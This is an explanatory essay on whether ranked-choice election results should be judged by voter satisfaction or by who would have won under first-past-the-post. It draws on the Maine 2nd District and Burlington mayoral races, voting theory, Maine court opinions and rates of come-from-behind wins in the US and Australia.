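# Judging ranked-choice election results by voter satisfaction and by who would have won under first-past-the-post

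## How a ranked-choice count works and what it means to judge its result

Ranked-choice voting (RCV), or instant-runoff voting, is a method for electing one person to an office. Voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, election officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and move each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice. They repeat this until one candidate has a majority of the ballots still in the count. *Reform Meets Reality* (Kincannon, Menon and Thorning, 2025) notes that most voters in the United States are more familiar with first-past-the-post, or plurality voting, in which each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, with or without a majority.

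The two methods can yield different winners from the same ballots. They did so in Maine's 2nd Congressional District in November 2018, in what CNN (2018) described as the first congressional race in US history decided by a ranked count. The Republican incumbent, Bruce Poliquin, had the most first choices, but his Democratic challenger, Jared Golden, won after the state transferred the ballots cast for two independents. People who dispute a result like this usually ask either whether voters are satisfied with it or who would have won if only first choices had counted.

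### The count in Maine

The ballot listed Poliquin, Golden and the independents Tiffany Bond and William Hoar, with a space for a write-in. It had five columns beside the names, one for each rank, and voters could fill in as many as they liked. Poliquin and three of his supporters each marked only the first column, for him, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Decision and Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018), which rejected their challenge to the ranked-choice law. Other voters marked the same candidate in every column, which has the same effect as marking that candidate once.

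The official figures, from the state's *Summary Report* (2018), run as follows.

| | Round 1 | Change | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Golden (Democrat) | 132,013 (45.58%) | +10,427 | 142,440 (50.62%) |
| Bruce Poliquin (Republican) | 134,184 (46.33%) | +4,747 | 138,931 (49.38%) |
| Tiffany Bond (independent) | 16,552 (5.71%) | −16,552 | eliminated |
| William Hoar (independent) | 6,875 (2.37%) | −6,875 | eliminated |
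| Ballots still counting | 289,624 | −8,253 | 281,371 |
| Ballots not counting | 6,453 | +8,253 | 14,706 |
| All ballots cast | 296,077 | | 296,077 |

A first-round majority required 144,813 votes, and Poliquin was 10,629 short. The state then eliminated Bond and Hoar together, a shortcut called batch elimination. Their combined 23,427 votes were far below Golden's total, so neither could have won, whatever the lower rankings on the ballots. Officials checked which of the two remaining candidates, if either, each of those 23,427 ballots ranked higher. About 45% went to Golden, 20% to Poliquin and 35% to neither.

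Eliminating the two independents one at a time gives the same result as eliminating them together, as Penrose explained in *What is batch elimination* for FairVote, an organisation that campaigns for ranked-choice voting. RCVis' *2018 Maine 2nd Congressional District* (2020), an unofficial tabulation whose final totals fall within 50 votes of the official ones, shows Hoar eliminated first. Of his ballots, 2,606 pass to Bond, 1,193 to Golden and 884 to Poliquin, who still leads by 1,862. Bond, who now has 19,158 ballots, is eliminated next, and Golden overtakes Poliquin by gaining 9,191 of them to Poliquin's 3,813. Maine has since repealed batch elimination and now removes one candidate per round.

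Slightly different totals have also been published. The Maine Secretary of State's *Results of CD2 ranked-choice election now complete* (2018), issued on the day of the count, gave Golden 139,231 votes and Poliquin 136,326. Staff then found that 6,125 votes were missing from that tabulation, according to the Maine Secretary of State's *Explanation of CD2 Final Tabulation* (2018). The table uses the corrected figures. Poliquin requested a recount but called it off after officials had gone through 165,000 ballots without a substantial change.

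### Exhausted ballots and the meaning of a majority

A ballot is exhausted when it drops out of the count because every candidate ranked on it has lost. Maine's legal definition is wider. Under the Maine Legislature's *Determination of winner in election for an office elected by ranked-choice voting*, a ballot is also exhausted if the voter gave two candidates the same rank at the point where the ballot would next count, or skipped two or more ranks in a row before reaching a candidate still in the race. By that definition, 14,706 ballots, or 4.97% of those cast, were exhausted by the end of the count. Of these, 5,582 were entirely blank and would not have helped elect anyone under any voting rule. The 8,253 that dropped out between rounds are specific to ranked-choice voting. Most came from voters who ranked only one candidate, with 3,957 ranking only Bond and 1,939 only Hoar.

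The ballots do not show why those voters stopped ranking candidates, because someone who disliked both major-party candidates equally would have left the same marks as someone who wrongly expected Bond or Hoar to avoid elimination. James Gimpel, a political scientist who testified for Poliquin's side, inferred that the voters had made that mistake, though he had not consulted any interviews with Maine voters.

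Opponents of ranked-choice voting and election officials describe exhausted ballots in opposite ways. *A False Majority* (Crepeau and Sigaud 2019), a report from the conservative Maine Heritage Policy Center, says a voter whose ballot is exhausted might as well have stayed at home, because the final tally leaves the ballot out. The glossary in the Maine Secretary of State's *Ranked-choice voting in Maine* compares the same voter to someone who backs a losing candidate in a plurality race. It says the vote counted and stays with the candidate who received it.

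Whether Golden won a majority depends on which ballots are counted. His final total was 50.62% of the ballots still counting in round two, 49.2% of the ballots with a valid vote in round one, and 48.1% of all ballots cast. Pildes and Parsons (2021) note in *The Legality of Ranked-Choice Voting* that the method guarantees the winner a majority of the final-round votes, but not of the votes cast. (Parsons is also a legal fellow at FairVote.) Poliquin had no majority by any of these measures. To overtake Golden, he would have needed about 71% of the 8,253 exhausted ballots, but the Bond and Hoar voters who expressed a preference between the two men had favoured Golden by more than two to one.

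### The same ballots under first-past-the-post

If Maine had counted only first choices, Poliquin would have won by 2,171 votes with 46% of the vote. Maine still elects its governor and state legislators that way in general elections, because the state's highest court interpreted the state constitution as requiring a plurality rule for those offices. Poliquin was the first-choice leader, meaning the candidate with the most first choices. Golden's victory was a come-from-behind win, meaning he won without leading on first choices. The term also covers two-round elections won by the first-round runner-up.

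In November 2026 the same district went to a ranked count again, because Maine now requires a first-round winner to have more than half of all ballots cast, including blank ones. The Republican Paul LePage had 49.89% on that basis. He led the Democrat Matthew Dunlap on first choices and beat him in the final round with 50.81% (Hutchinson 2026, *Ranked choice voting confirms LePage win in Maine 2nd District*). This time, counting those ballots by first choices alone gives the same winner.

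A recount comparison counts only the first choices on the ranked ballots as cast, which shows exactly who led on those ballots. A full counterfactual is broader, covering what would have happened if the whole election had been held under another rule, with voters, candidates and parties free to act differently. The difference matters in Maine because Bond told the court, in a filing that the Federal Judicial Center quotes, that she entered the race expecting ranked-choice voting to keep her from becoming a "spoiler", a minor candidate who tips the result by drawing votes from a major one. The recount comparison keeps Bond on the ballot with all 16,552 of her votes, but she might not have run under first-past-the-post.

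Ranked ballots also allow a comparison that uses neither rule. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat each of the others one-on-one, according to the rankings. The last round of the Maine count was in effect a one-on-one contest between Golden and Poliquin, and Golden won, so Poliquin cannot have been the Condorcet winner. It is harder to tell from the published rounds whether Golden was, because they do not show how many of Poliquin's 134,184 first-choice voters ranked Bond above Golden. The count never needed those voters' lower choices. They are in the cast vote record, an anonymous file of every ballot's rankings that anyone can use to recount the election under another rule. Maine law now requires the Secretary of State to post this file online once the results are certified.

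### Two standards for judging the result

Under the satisfaction standard, a ranked-choice result is good if voters are satisfied with it. This claim is too vague to test because it doesn't specify a comparison. Maine's 2nd District split almost evenly between Golden and Poliquin, and either winner would have left close to half the voters with someone they had ranked lower or not ranked at all. Researchers call the difference in satisfaction or trust between those who backed the winner and those who backed a loser the winner-loser gap. Because some gap was likely whoever won, unhappiness among Poliquin's voters would be little evidence about the counting rule. One useful test would compare voters' satisfaction with Golden to how satisfied they would have been with Poliquin. Another would keep the winner the same and measure whether voters think less of him when he wins through transfers than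 when he wins on a single count. The two tests could easily give different results, since the first is about who won and the second is about how the votes were counted.

By the first-past-the-post standard, a ranked-choice result is suspect if first-past-the-post would have chosen someone else. Poliquin applied this standard after the count when he said that he had won "the constitutional 'one-person, one-vote' first choice election", in a statement printed in Roll Call's *Maine’s Bruce Poliquin Loses in Ranked-Choice Voting* (2018). Supporters of ranked-choice voting make the same comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. In Maine's June 2026 primaries, Hannah Pingree, running for governor, and Dunlap, running for Congress, both won Democratic nominations after trailing on first choices. FairVote's *Maine releases ranked choice voting primary results* presented the ranked counts as having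 saved the parties from nominating candidates with only 27% to 38% of the vote. Ellis (2026), in *Maine*, a consultant's newsletter on the same primaries, said the redistribution "altered the final outcome" in two races, which implies that the first-choice leader was the natural winner.

This standard combines a factual claim, that first-past-the-post would have elected someone else, with a judgement that the difference counts for or against the ranked result. A recount comparison can establish the factual claim for the ballots as cast, but not for the election as a whole, and it cannot establish the judgement. Pildes and Parsons treat both rules as methods for measuring popular support. On that view, a disagreement between the rules shows that they measure support differently, and a further argument has to establish which measure is better. The standard also does not test results on which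 the two rules agree, so LePage's win in 2026 passes automatically, whether or not most voters in the district would have preferred some third candidate.

Both standards, as used here, apply to elections for a single office. Most of the evidence on them comes from the United States, with some from Australia and elsewhere. Ranked ballots can also fill several seats at once through the single transferable vote, which Kincannon and colleagues include under ranked-choice voting. Those elections raise a separate question about how seats are divided among groups of voters.

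### Satisfaction, acceptance and legitimacy

As governor of Maine in 2018, LePage had to certify Golden's election. He signed the certificate, wrote "stolen election" beside his signature and posted a photograph of it. In an accompanying message, which the Washington Examiner printed, he complained that ranked-choice voting had delivered "simply a plurality measured differently", had not kept big money out of politics and had not made the election more civil. A single survey question about whether he was "satisfied" would not have distinguished between these complaints.

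Satisfaction with the outcome is how content a voter is with who won. Satisfaction with the method concerns the ballot and the count, such as whether ranking is easy, whether the voter likes having the option and whether the tally is understandable. Satisfaction with the campaign concerns its tone, its spending and the choice of candidates. Satisfaction with democracy is broader, and surveys usually measure it by asking how well democracy works in the respondent's country. A voter can be satisfied with some of these and dissatisfied with others. For example, a Golden voter in 2018 might have been pleased with the winner but found the ballot tiresome, hated the advertising and thought American democracy was working badly.

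Published arguments often confuse one of these with another. Hutchinson's account of LePage's 2026 victory cites a poll in which 82% of Mainers called ranked-choice voting easy and 57% liked being able to rank candidates. Those answers concern the method and date from 2024, so they cannot show what anyone thought of LePage's win. Academic measures can also combine these distinct judgements. In a survey experiment modelled on the 2018 result, which Joseph Cerrone and Cynthia McClintock summarised for the Electoral Reform Research Group, the "Satisfaction Score" combines seven indicators, including usability, fairness, legitimacy and support.

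Acceptance is different from any kind of satisfaction. It means being willing to treat a result as binding, especially after losing. Poliquin eventually dropped his lawsuit and conceded, though nothing suggests that he had come to like the outcome. Elections depend on acceptance because every contested election disappoints somebody. Low satisfaction among losing voters is therefore not necessarily a sign of trouble, but a refusal by even a small minority to let the winner take office would be.

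An election result is legitimate in the empirical sense if people believe it is rightful, and in the normative sense if it is rightful. LePage gave the result legal effect but wrote when he certified it that he did not think it rightful, which shows that someone can accept a result without believing it is legitimate. A poll could measure how many Mainers agreed with him. Whether they were right is a normative question that depends on how a fair rule for choosing one winner should treat a voter's second choice.

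## What theory says about the two standards

On 3 March 2009, voters in Burlington, Vermont, elected a mayor by ranked-choice voting. Five candidates ran: the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss, the Democrat Andy Montroll, the Republican Kurt Wright, the independent Dan Smith and the Green James Simpson. Kiss won, but voting theorists still discuss the election because three reasonable ways of counting the same ballots give three different winners.

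### Three winners in Burlington

*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) reproduces the ballots after the count had eliminated Smith and Simpson and moved their supporters' ballots to the next choice. "None" in the table means the voter ranked neither of the other two remaining candidates.

| Top choice | Next choice | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
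| Kiss | Montroll | 2,043 |
| Kiss | Wright | 371 |
| Kiss | None | 568 |
| Montroll | Kiss | 1,332 |
| Montroll | Wright | 767 |
| Montroll | None | 455 |
| Wright | Kiss | 495 |
| Wright | Montroll | 1,513 |
| Wright | None | 1,289 |

Wright has the most top-choice votes, with 3,297 to Kiss's 2,982 and Montroll's 2,554. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) points out that Wright would also have won under first-past-the-post with all five candidates on the ballot.

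The ranked-choice count eliminates Montroll, who is last. Of his ballots, 1,332 go to Kiss, 767 go to Wright and 455 drop out of the count. Kiss beats Wright by 4,314 to 4,064.

Comparing the candidates two at a time produces a third winner, Montroll. Against Kiss, he has his own 2,554 ballots plus 1,513 from Wright's voters who ranked him next, for a total of 4,067. Kiss has his own 2,982 plus 495 from Wright's voters, for a total of 3,477. Against Wright, Montroll gains 2,043 ballots from Kiss's voters and wins by 4,597 to 3,668. Montroll is therefore the Condorcet winner, although the ranked-choice count eliminated him before Kiss or Wright.

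Each of the three candidates has a weakness. Wright would have lost a two-way race against either rival, and Kiss would have lost one against Montroll. Montroll had the fewest top choices of the three, and his 4,067 votes against Kiss are only 46% of the 8,833 ballots, because 1,289 of Wright's voters ranked neither Montroll nor Kiss. Kiss would have needed about 73% of those voters to overtake Montroll.

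In a ranked-choice count, extra first-place votes can also make the winner lose. Suppose that 750 of Wright's voters, 450 who had ranked only him and 300 who had ranked Kiss second, had moved Kiss up to first place. Kiss would then have had 3,732 top choices and Wright 2,547, seven fewer than Montroll. The count would have eliminated Wright instead of Montroll, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927. Theorists call this a failure of monotonicity, the principle that extra support should never hurt a candidate.

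The 1,513 voters who ranked Wright first, Montroll second and Kiss last had the most reason to complain, because Kiss won. If 372 of them had ranked Montroll first, Wright would have been eliminated and Montroll would have won. Supporters of ranked-choice voting often tell people they can safely rank their favourite first, but that advice was wrong for these voters.

Such cases are rare. Graham-Squire and McCune searched 182 American ranked-choice elections from 2004 to 2022 in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. They found three in which extra support could have made the winner lose, and seven in which some voters would have done better by ranking a compromise candidate higher. They doubt that voters could exploit either flaw, because doing so requires accurately predicting the order of elimination.

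### The circularity problem

Someone who says that the ranked count took the mayoralty from Wright has to explain why it was his. If they say it was his because he had the most first choices, they are assuming that first-past-the-post is the correct rule and faulting ranked-choice voting for departing from it. Someone who says that the count corrected a mistake by electing Kiss likewise assumes that ranked-choice voting is the correct rule, and both still have to give a reason for preferring one rule to the other.

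Ordinary descriptions of elections can hide the assumption that a first choice is a vote. In Maine's 2018 congressional race, Bruce Poliquin had the most first choices. His side told the appeals court that he had "won a plurality of the votes" (*Baber Appellant Initial Documents*, 2018), and *Ranked-Choice Voting*, Reagan's (2023) neutral summary of the litigation for the Federal Judicial Center, also calls him the plurality winner. Whether he had the most votes depends on whether a first choice is a whole vote or only part of one, which is the point in dispute.

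The same problem affects statistics on how often the two rules disagree. If the first-choice leader loses in 5 of every 100 ranked-choice elections, an opponent can present the 5 as elections in which the method overrode the voters, or the 95 as evidence that it is a slow and expensive way of reaching the same result. A supporter can present the 5 as elections in which the method kept a split vote from deciding the winner, or the 95 as evidence that the change is nothing to fear. The rate is compatible with all four claims because it measures how different the rules are, not which is better. FairVote cited changed winners as evidence of success after Maine's June 2026 primaries, while Poliquin treated his own case as evidence of a wrong.

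Rates of "majority failure" can be misread in a similar way. In 95 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, or 52%, the ranked-choice winner finished with less than half of all votes cast. Opponents can fairly cite this figure against the slogan that ranked-choice voting guarantees a majority, and Graham-Squire and McCune advise advocates to change their rhetoric. But the figure doesn't favor first-past-the-post, because the database includes only elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. The first-past-the-post winner would therefore have lacked a majority in all 182.

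Some of those shortfalls are also avoidable. Where the ballot had too few ranks for the number of candidates, 57 of 72 winners lacked a majority of all votes. Where voters could rank every candidate, 38 of 110 winners lacked one. In the second group, a winner may lack a majority because many voters have no preference between the finalists, which no voting rule can change.

The Condorcet standard is open to the same charge of circularity. Theorists call it a "Condorcet failure" when a rule does not elect the Condorcet winner, a term that assumes this candidate ought to win. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, the Democrat Mary Peltola led on first choices and won the ranked count, so the result passes a first-past-the-post test. But about 88,000 voters ranked the Republican Nick Begich above her, and about 79,000 ranked her above him, so whether the result was wrong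 depends on the standard used.

A non-circular argument has to start from a principle that people on both sides could accept before choosing a rule. Fogarty (2019), in *A Social Choice Theoretic Comparison of Ranked Choice and First Past the Post Voting*, proposes that an election should never choose a candidate who would lose to every other candidate one-on-one. First-past-the-post can elect such a candidate, but ranked-choice voting cannot, because its winner has to beat the other finalist in the last round. In Burlington, Wright would have lost one-on-one to each of the other two leading candidates.

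First-past-the-post does better on other principles. For example, gaining first choices never hurts a candidate under that rule. Both rules violate some principles, such as the one, which many people hold, that a losing candidate's presence should not change who wins. If Wright had not been on the Burlington ballot, ranked-choice voting would have elected Montroll instead of Kiss. Under first-past-the-post, the same rankings would have elected Wright, but he would have lost if either Kiss or Montroll had withdrawn.

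Fogarty concludes that choosing a voting rule means choosing among flaws. That is right, but the flaws may not be equally serious. Electing a candidate who would lose to every rival one-on-one seems worse than a paradox that would appear only if several hundred voters had changed their ballots. A defender of first-past-the-post can reply that this judgment counts a grudging second choice as much as an enthusiastic first one.

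### Riker's challenge

The political scientist William Riker drew a more radical conclusion from disagreements of this kind. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that election results cannot express a popular will, because different methods, each fair by some sensible test, can produce different winners from the same preferences. Nothing in the preferences shows which method is right. On this view, supporters of Wright, Kiss and Montroll would all be wrong to say that the people of Burlington had chosen their candidate, because the voting rule determined which of the three won.

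Riker also argued that election results can be manipulated. Majority preferences can form a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. Whoever controls the options or the order of voting can then steer the result, and so can voters who misstate their preferences. Observers see only the votes, so they cannot tell a sincere result from a manipulated one. Riker still thought elections were worth having because they let voters remove officials, which puts some limit on what officials will do.

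In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie argued that Riker's examples of conflicting methods relied on unusual sets of preferences, and that commonly used methods generally agree when preferences resemble those of real electorates. He also re-examined the historical episodes that Riker had presented as cycles and argued that the evidence did not support that reading. Mackie and other critics also argued that Riker's reasoning undermines his own defence of elections, since a result that is meaningless when it puts someone in office is equally meaningless when it removes someone.

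Ballot data now available support Mackie's view that cycles are rare. Todd and Volić examined 538 ranked elections from the United States, including 28 for offices in the American Psychological Association, and found a Condorcet winner in 536. They also found a Condorcet winner in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council contests and in all 328 Australian elections they examined. One of the two American exceptions was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, where Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

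The agreement has been observed in large public elections, but logic doesn't guarantee it. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in only 74% of 22,309 online polls, many of them tiny. In public elections, ranked-choice voting also usually elects the Condorcet winner. It did so in 179 of the 181 elections in Graham-Squire and McCune's database that had one, and the two exceptions were in Burlington and Alaska.

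These findings are good evidence against the claim that election results are arbitrary in general. They are less useful for settling a dispute, because people argue about results mainly when the methods disagree. They also don't answer Riker's point about manipulation, because the researchers had only the rankings that voters chose to submit, among the candidates who chose to run. Burlington, though, had no cycle, so anyone who accepts one-on-one majorities as the test has a definite answer there. Riker's remaining objection is that accepting the test is itself a choice.

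### Fair procedures, good results and the consent of losers

A voter might reasonably say that none of this matters, because Burlington had a rule and Kiss won under it. On this procedural view of normative legitimacy, a result is rightful when officials applied a fair rule, fixed in advance, equally to everyone. The alternative is to judge a result by its content, for example by whether a majority preferred the winner to each rival, or by the winner's overall benefit to voters, which economists call utility.

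In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished procedures that have an independently correct outcome from those that don't. The correct verdict in a criminal trial doesn't depend on the trial, so a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. A series of fair bets has no correct result other than the one the bets produce. Theorists can score voting rules by how often they find the right winner if elections are like trials, but not if they are like fair bets.

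The procedural view rules out one common complaint, that Wright should have been mayor because he would have won under first-past-the-post. Burlington had agreed to fill the office another way. Had it used first-past-the-post, Wright would have been the rightful mayor, and Montroll's strength one-on-one would have given him no claim either. But a promise to follow whatever rule it adopts doesn't help a city choose one. For that, the city needs some account of what makes a procedure fair.

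The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two candidates, simple majority rule is the only rule that always gives an answer, treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. First-past-the-post and ranked-choice voting both reduce to majority rule when only two people run, and both still treat voters and candidates alike when there are more. Under first-past-the-post, gaining support never hurts a candidate, but everything below a voter's first choice is ignored. Ranked-choice voting uses some of the lower choices, but in cases like Burlington, gaining support can make a candidate lose. May's theorem explains why people rarely dispute the rule in a two-way race, but it gives no reason to prefer either system when three or more candidates run.

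Someone who judges elections by their results can treat voters' satisfaction with the winner as imperfect evidence that the voting rule produced a good result. Someone with a procedural view cares less about whether voters like the winner and more about whether those who lost still regard the process as binding.

Christopher Anderson, André Blais, Shaun Bowler and colleagues argue in *Losers' Consent* (2005) that a democracy's survival depends on losers accepting results they dislike, even though they have a reason to resist the system that put their opponents in power. They found that the gap between winners' and losers' support for the system varies with a country's institutions and with voters' experience of winning and losing. People can bear a loss more easily if they think that the contest was fair and that they might win the next one.

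Either rule can leave voters aggrieved. Under ranked-choice voting, a candidate can lead the published first count and then lose, which makes it easy for supporters to claim the victory was stolen. Under first-past-the-post, a candidate can win because opponents split their votes. Wright would have won this way in Burlington, against the wishes of most of the 5,536 voters, out of 8,833, who ranked Kiss or Montroll highest among the final three candidates. We cannot tell from theory which group would resent its loss more. Burlington later repealed ranked-choice voting, but the repeal vote alone cannot show whether the losers had refused to accept Kiss as mayor.

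Maine has had a far more serious breakdown of losers' consent. Its 1820 constitution required a majority to elect a governor. Pildes and Parsons recount that in 1878 no candidate won a majority, and the legislature chose the Democrat although the Republican had more votes. After the next election, that governor threw out enough returns on technicalities to change control of the legislature, and two rival legislatures formed. Joshua Chamberlain, a Civil War general and former governor, took command of the state militia and kept the peace. In 1880 Maine amended its constitution to elect the governor by plurality. That amendment is now the main legal obstacle to ranked-choice voting in the state.

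### What counts as a vote in law

A majority is more than half of the votes, and a plurality is the highest number, whether or not it is more than half. The justices of the Maine Supreme Judicial Court used these definitions in a May 2017 advisory opinion on ranked-choice voting, which voters had approved the previous November. The state constitution requires a plurality of votes to elect governors, state senators and state representatives, so the justices had to decide whether a ranked-choice winner has one.

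The justices of Maine's highest court said unanimously that the state's new ranked-choice voting law conflicted with its constitution. In their view, the winner is the candidate who first obtains a plurality, and further rounds of counting prevent officials from recognising that winner. The opinion was not binding, but it led to Maine's present mix of ranked-choice and plurality elections.

Pildes and Parsons argue that the justices confused how much support a candidate needs (a plurality or a majority, for example) with how to measure that support (by a single choice or a ranking). On their account, the whole ranking is the vote, and nobody knows who has the most votes until the count ends. The leader after round one is like a candidate who is ahead with 27% of precincts reporting.

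They support this reading with the history of plurality clauses, which nearly 40 state constitutions contain in some form. States adopted them to end repeated elections and to stop legislatures from choosing the winner. Ranked-choice voting causes neither problem, since voters fill in one ballot and the count produces a winner. Massachusetts's highest court reasoned similarly in 1941, when it said that a voter under a preferential system casts only one effective vote.

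Their sharpest objection is that the justices' reasoning did not depend on the word "plurality". Suppose a constitution required a majority, and candidates A, B and C had 47%, 45% and 8% of first choices. If only first choices count as votes, nobody has a majority, and B's win with 52% after transfers would be invalid too. The dispute is therefore about what "vote" means. The argument is persuasive, though its authors are not disinterested, since Parsons represented FairVote in the 2017 proceeding.

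Poliquin's lawsuit, *Baber v. Dunlap*, raised a similar question under the federal constitution in December 2018. His side argued that Article I, which governs elections to Congress, requires first-past-the-post. Judge Lance Walker of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine found nothing in the text to support this. He wrote that the framers knew the difference between a plurality and a majority and specified neither for the House. Early American practice did not support Poliquin's argument either. In New Hampshire in 1785, George Atkinson received the most votes for governor but no majority, and the legislature gave the office to John Langdon.

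Walker also rejected the "one person, one vote" argument because the ranked ballot treated all voters equally. He thought voters should decide whether ranked-choice voting is the better method. In a footnote, his only mention of Burlington, he confuses the monotonicity problem, in which extra support can hurt a candidate, with the separate problem that the winner may be someone most voters do not prefer. The error did not affect the case, because Poliquin's own expert had found no monotonicity problem in the Maine race.

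State courts have since disagreed. In *Kohlhaas v. State* (2022), the Alaska Supreme Court upheld ranked-choice voting under a clause that gives the governorship to the candidate with "the greatest number of votes". It criticised the Maine justices for treating the first round as final even though they cited no text that required this.

Maine's legislature then tried again with a new bill, L.D. 1666. Pildes and Parsons had suggested that a statute could describe rankings as choices or preferences that become a vote only when the count ends, and the bill took much the same approach. It used "rankings" and "tabulation" where the earlier law had "votes" and "counts", and it defined the ballot as an instruction that produces a single vote in the final round. Lawmakers asked the justices for another opinion before sending the bill back to the governor. They warned that a candidate who led the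 local counts and then lost could contest the result and delay seating a governor.

All six justices of the Maine Supreme Judicial Court answered on 6 April 2026 that the bill would be unconstitutional (*Opinion of the Justices of the Supreme Judicial Court*, 2026). This time they focused on the word "vote". Maine's constitution has local officials receive, sort, count and declare the votes, then send the state lists of each candidate's total. The justices inferred that a vote is a single choice that officials count once, and that the legislature cannot redefine it. They said Alaska was different because its constitution leaves such details to its legislature.

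This opinion is stronger than the 2017 one because it addresses the question that Pildes and Parsons had identified and ties the answer to particular passages. It is also narrower, since a state without Maine's detailed counting provisions could accept the reasoning and still allow ranked-choice voting. The inference remains open to challenge because rules about how towns report totals do not obviously limit what a voter may write on a ballot. The justices also acknowledged that towns could send more detailed lists, though they thought this irrelevant.

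The League of Women Voters of Maine, which had helped draft the bill, complained that the justices offered little legal analysis and seemed to misunderstand how ranked-choice votes are counted. The Maine Policy Institute, a conservative group, thought the opinion was firmly grounded in the constitution's text and structure.

The justices said they were not judging whether ranked-choice voting was wise, and that Maine could adopt it for state offices by amending its constitution. An amendment requires a two-thirds vote in each legislative chamber and a majority of those voting in a referendum.

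## Recounting ranked ballots as first-past-the-post votes

Anyone with the ballots from a ranked-choice election can count them by rankings and by first choices alone. Analysts have compared the two counts for several hundred American elections, and Australian results allow the same comparison for many more. The two counts usually produce the same winner. Estimates of how often they differ range from about 4% to more than 15%, partly because people divide by different totals.

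### From rankings to a first-past-the-post winner

An analyst starts with the cast vote record, which most American jurisdictions with ranked-choice voting now release, according to FairVote's *Analyzing Maine’s primary results*. The analyst counts only the first choice on each ballot and checks whether the leader also won the ranked-choice election. Official first-round results give the same totals, but the full record is needed for further questions, such as who would have won each one-on-one contest.

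A few ballots require judgement, such as those with a blank first column and a candidate marked in the second. A ranked count normally moves that candidate up to first, while a strict first-choice count might treat the ballot as blank. Differences in processing usually change the counts very little. For Alaska's August 2022 special US House election, Graham-Squire and McCune counted 27,070 ballots that ranked Nick Begich first, Sarah Palin second and Mary Peltola third, while the state counted 27,053.

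Maine's June 2026 Democratic primary for governor is a good worked example because five candidates ran and none came close to a majority of first choices.

| | First choices | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Nirav Shah | 58,606 (26.9%) | 86,950 (43.8%) |
| Hannah Pingree | 50,552 (23.2%) | 111,750 (56.2%) |
| Troy Jackson | 45,959 (21.1%) | eliminated |
| Shenna Bellows | 44,770 (20.6%) | eliminated |
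| Angus King III | 17,860 (8.2%) | eliminated |
| Ballots still counting | 217,747 | 198,700 |

The first-choice figures come from RCVis' *Democratic Primary for Maine Governor* (2026). The number of ballots in the final round comes from Decision Desk HQ (2026), an election-results company, and Pingree's total comes from FairVote. We subtracted Pingree's total from the number of final-round ballots to get Shah's.

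Shah led Pingree by 8,054 first-choice votes. Officials eliminated King, then Bellows, then Jackson, and 89,542 of those three candidates' ballots transferred to the two finalists, 61,198 to Pingree and 28,344 to Shah. Pingree therefore won by 24,800 votes. With the same first choices, Shah would have won the nomination under first-past-the-post with 27% of the vote, so an analyst would record this primary as one in which the two rules produce different winners.

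### How often the winner changes in the United States

According to reports from 2022, the two counts agreed on the winner in about 94% of American ranked-choice elections. A more recent FairVote tally lists 31 come-from-behind wins since 2004 among 487 single-winner races with three or more candidates, a disagreement rate of about 6%, which matches the earlier figure.

FairVote also gives the rate as 11%, and both numbers are correct. The 11% is the 31 come-from-behind wins divided by the 290 races that went beyond the first round. It leaves out the other 197 of the 487 races, where a come-from-behind win was impossible because one candidate had a majority of first choices and would win under either rule.

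Adding races with only two candidates, where the rules cannot disagree either, would lower the percentage. If American jurisdictions had held another 200 of these with ranked ballots, the same 31 would be 4.5% of 687 elections.

New York City's 2021 primaries are a real example of this. Nathan Lockwood, writing for the campaign group Rank the Vote, counted three come-from-behind wins in 63 contests, or 4.8%. Graham-Squire and McCune collected 41 New York elections from that year in which nobody had a first-round majority. If those were the only such contests, the three wins made up 7.3% of the contests that lower rankings could have affected.

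Which total to use depends on the question. A city deciding whether to adopt ranked-choice voting may want to know how often to expect a different winner over many elections, most of them not very close, and 6% is the better guide to that. For a candidate who leads on election night without a majority, the relevant figure is 11%, or about a one-in-nine chance of losing. A rate is incomplete without its denominator, and both sides of the debate have an interest in choosing the denominator that suits them.

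FairVote does not give a date for its total or say whether it includes the two come-from-behind wins in Maine's 2026 congressional and gubernatorial primaries. Adding those two would change each rate by less than one percentage point.

In 29 of the 31 races, the winner started in second place. The other two winners started third, both in elections to San Francisco's Board of Supervisors: Malia Cohen in the 10th District in 2010 and Myrna Melgar in the 7th in 2020. When three candidates remained in Melgar's race, Joel Engardio had 14,119 votes, Melgar 11,652 and Vilaska Nguyen 10,855. After Nguyen was eliminated, Melgar led Engardio by 18,561 to 16,370. A traditional runoff between the top two first-round candidates would have excluded her.

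Traditional runoffs overturn first-round leads more often than ranked counts do. FairVote estimates that the first-round leader loses about a third of runoffs in congressional primaries. The comparison is loose because a ranked count uses one set of ballots throughout, while turnout typically falls by nearly 40% in a runoff, so the voters change as well as the choices.

Alaska's primary sends four candidates to the general election regardless of party, so two Republicans may face one Democrat. The candidate with the most first choices may therefore not belong to the party with the most. According to FairVote, every candidate there who has come from behind to win has so far belonged to the party with the most first choices in total. These wins count as changed results when first choices are recounted by candidate, but not when they are recounted by party.

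### Australia's longer record

Australians elect their federal House of Representatives by the same method, which they call preferential voting, and must rank every candidate for the ballot to count. In 2013 the first-choice leader lost in 15 of 150 seats. All 15 leaders belonged to the Coalition, the conservative alliance of the Liberal and National parties. Labor candidates overtook 12 of them, and independents or smaller parties overtook three. In 2016 the first-choice leader lost in 16 seats, and Labor again benefited most.

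The American and Australian figures are only comparable when the denominators match.

| | First-choice leader lost | All races in the group | Races without a first-round majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States since 2004, three or more candidates | 31 | 6.4% of 487 | 10.7% of 290 |
| Australia 2013 | 15 | 10.0% of 150 | 15.5% of 97 |
| Australia 2016 | 16 | 10.7% of 150 | 15.7% of 102 |

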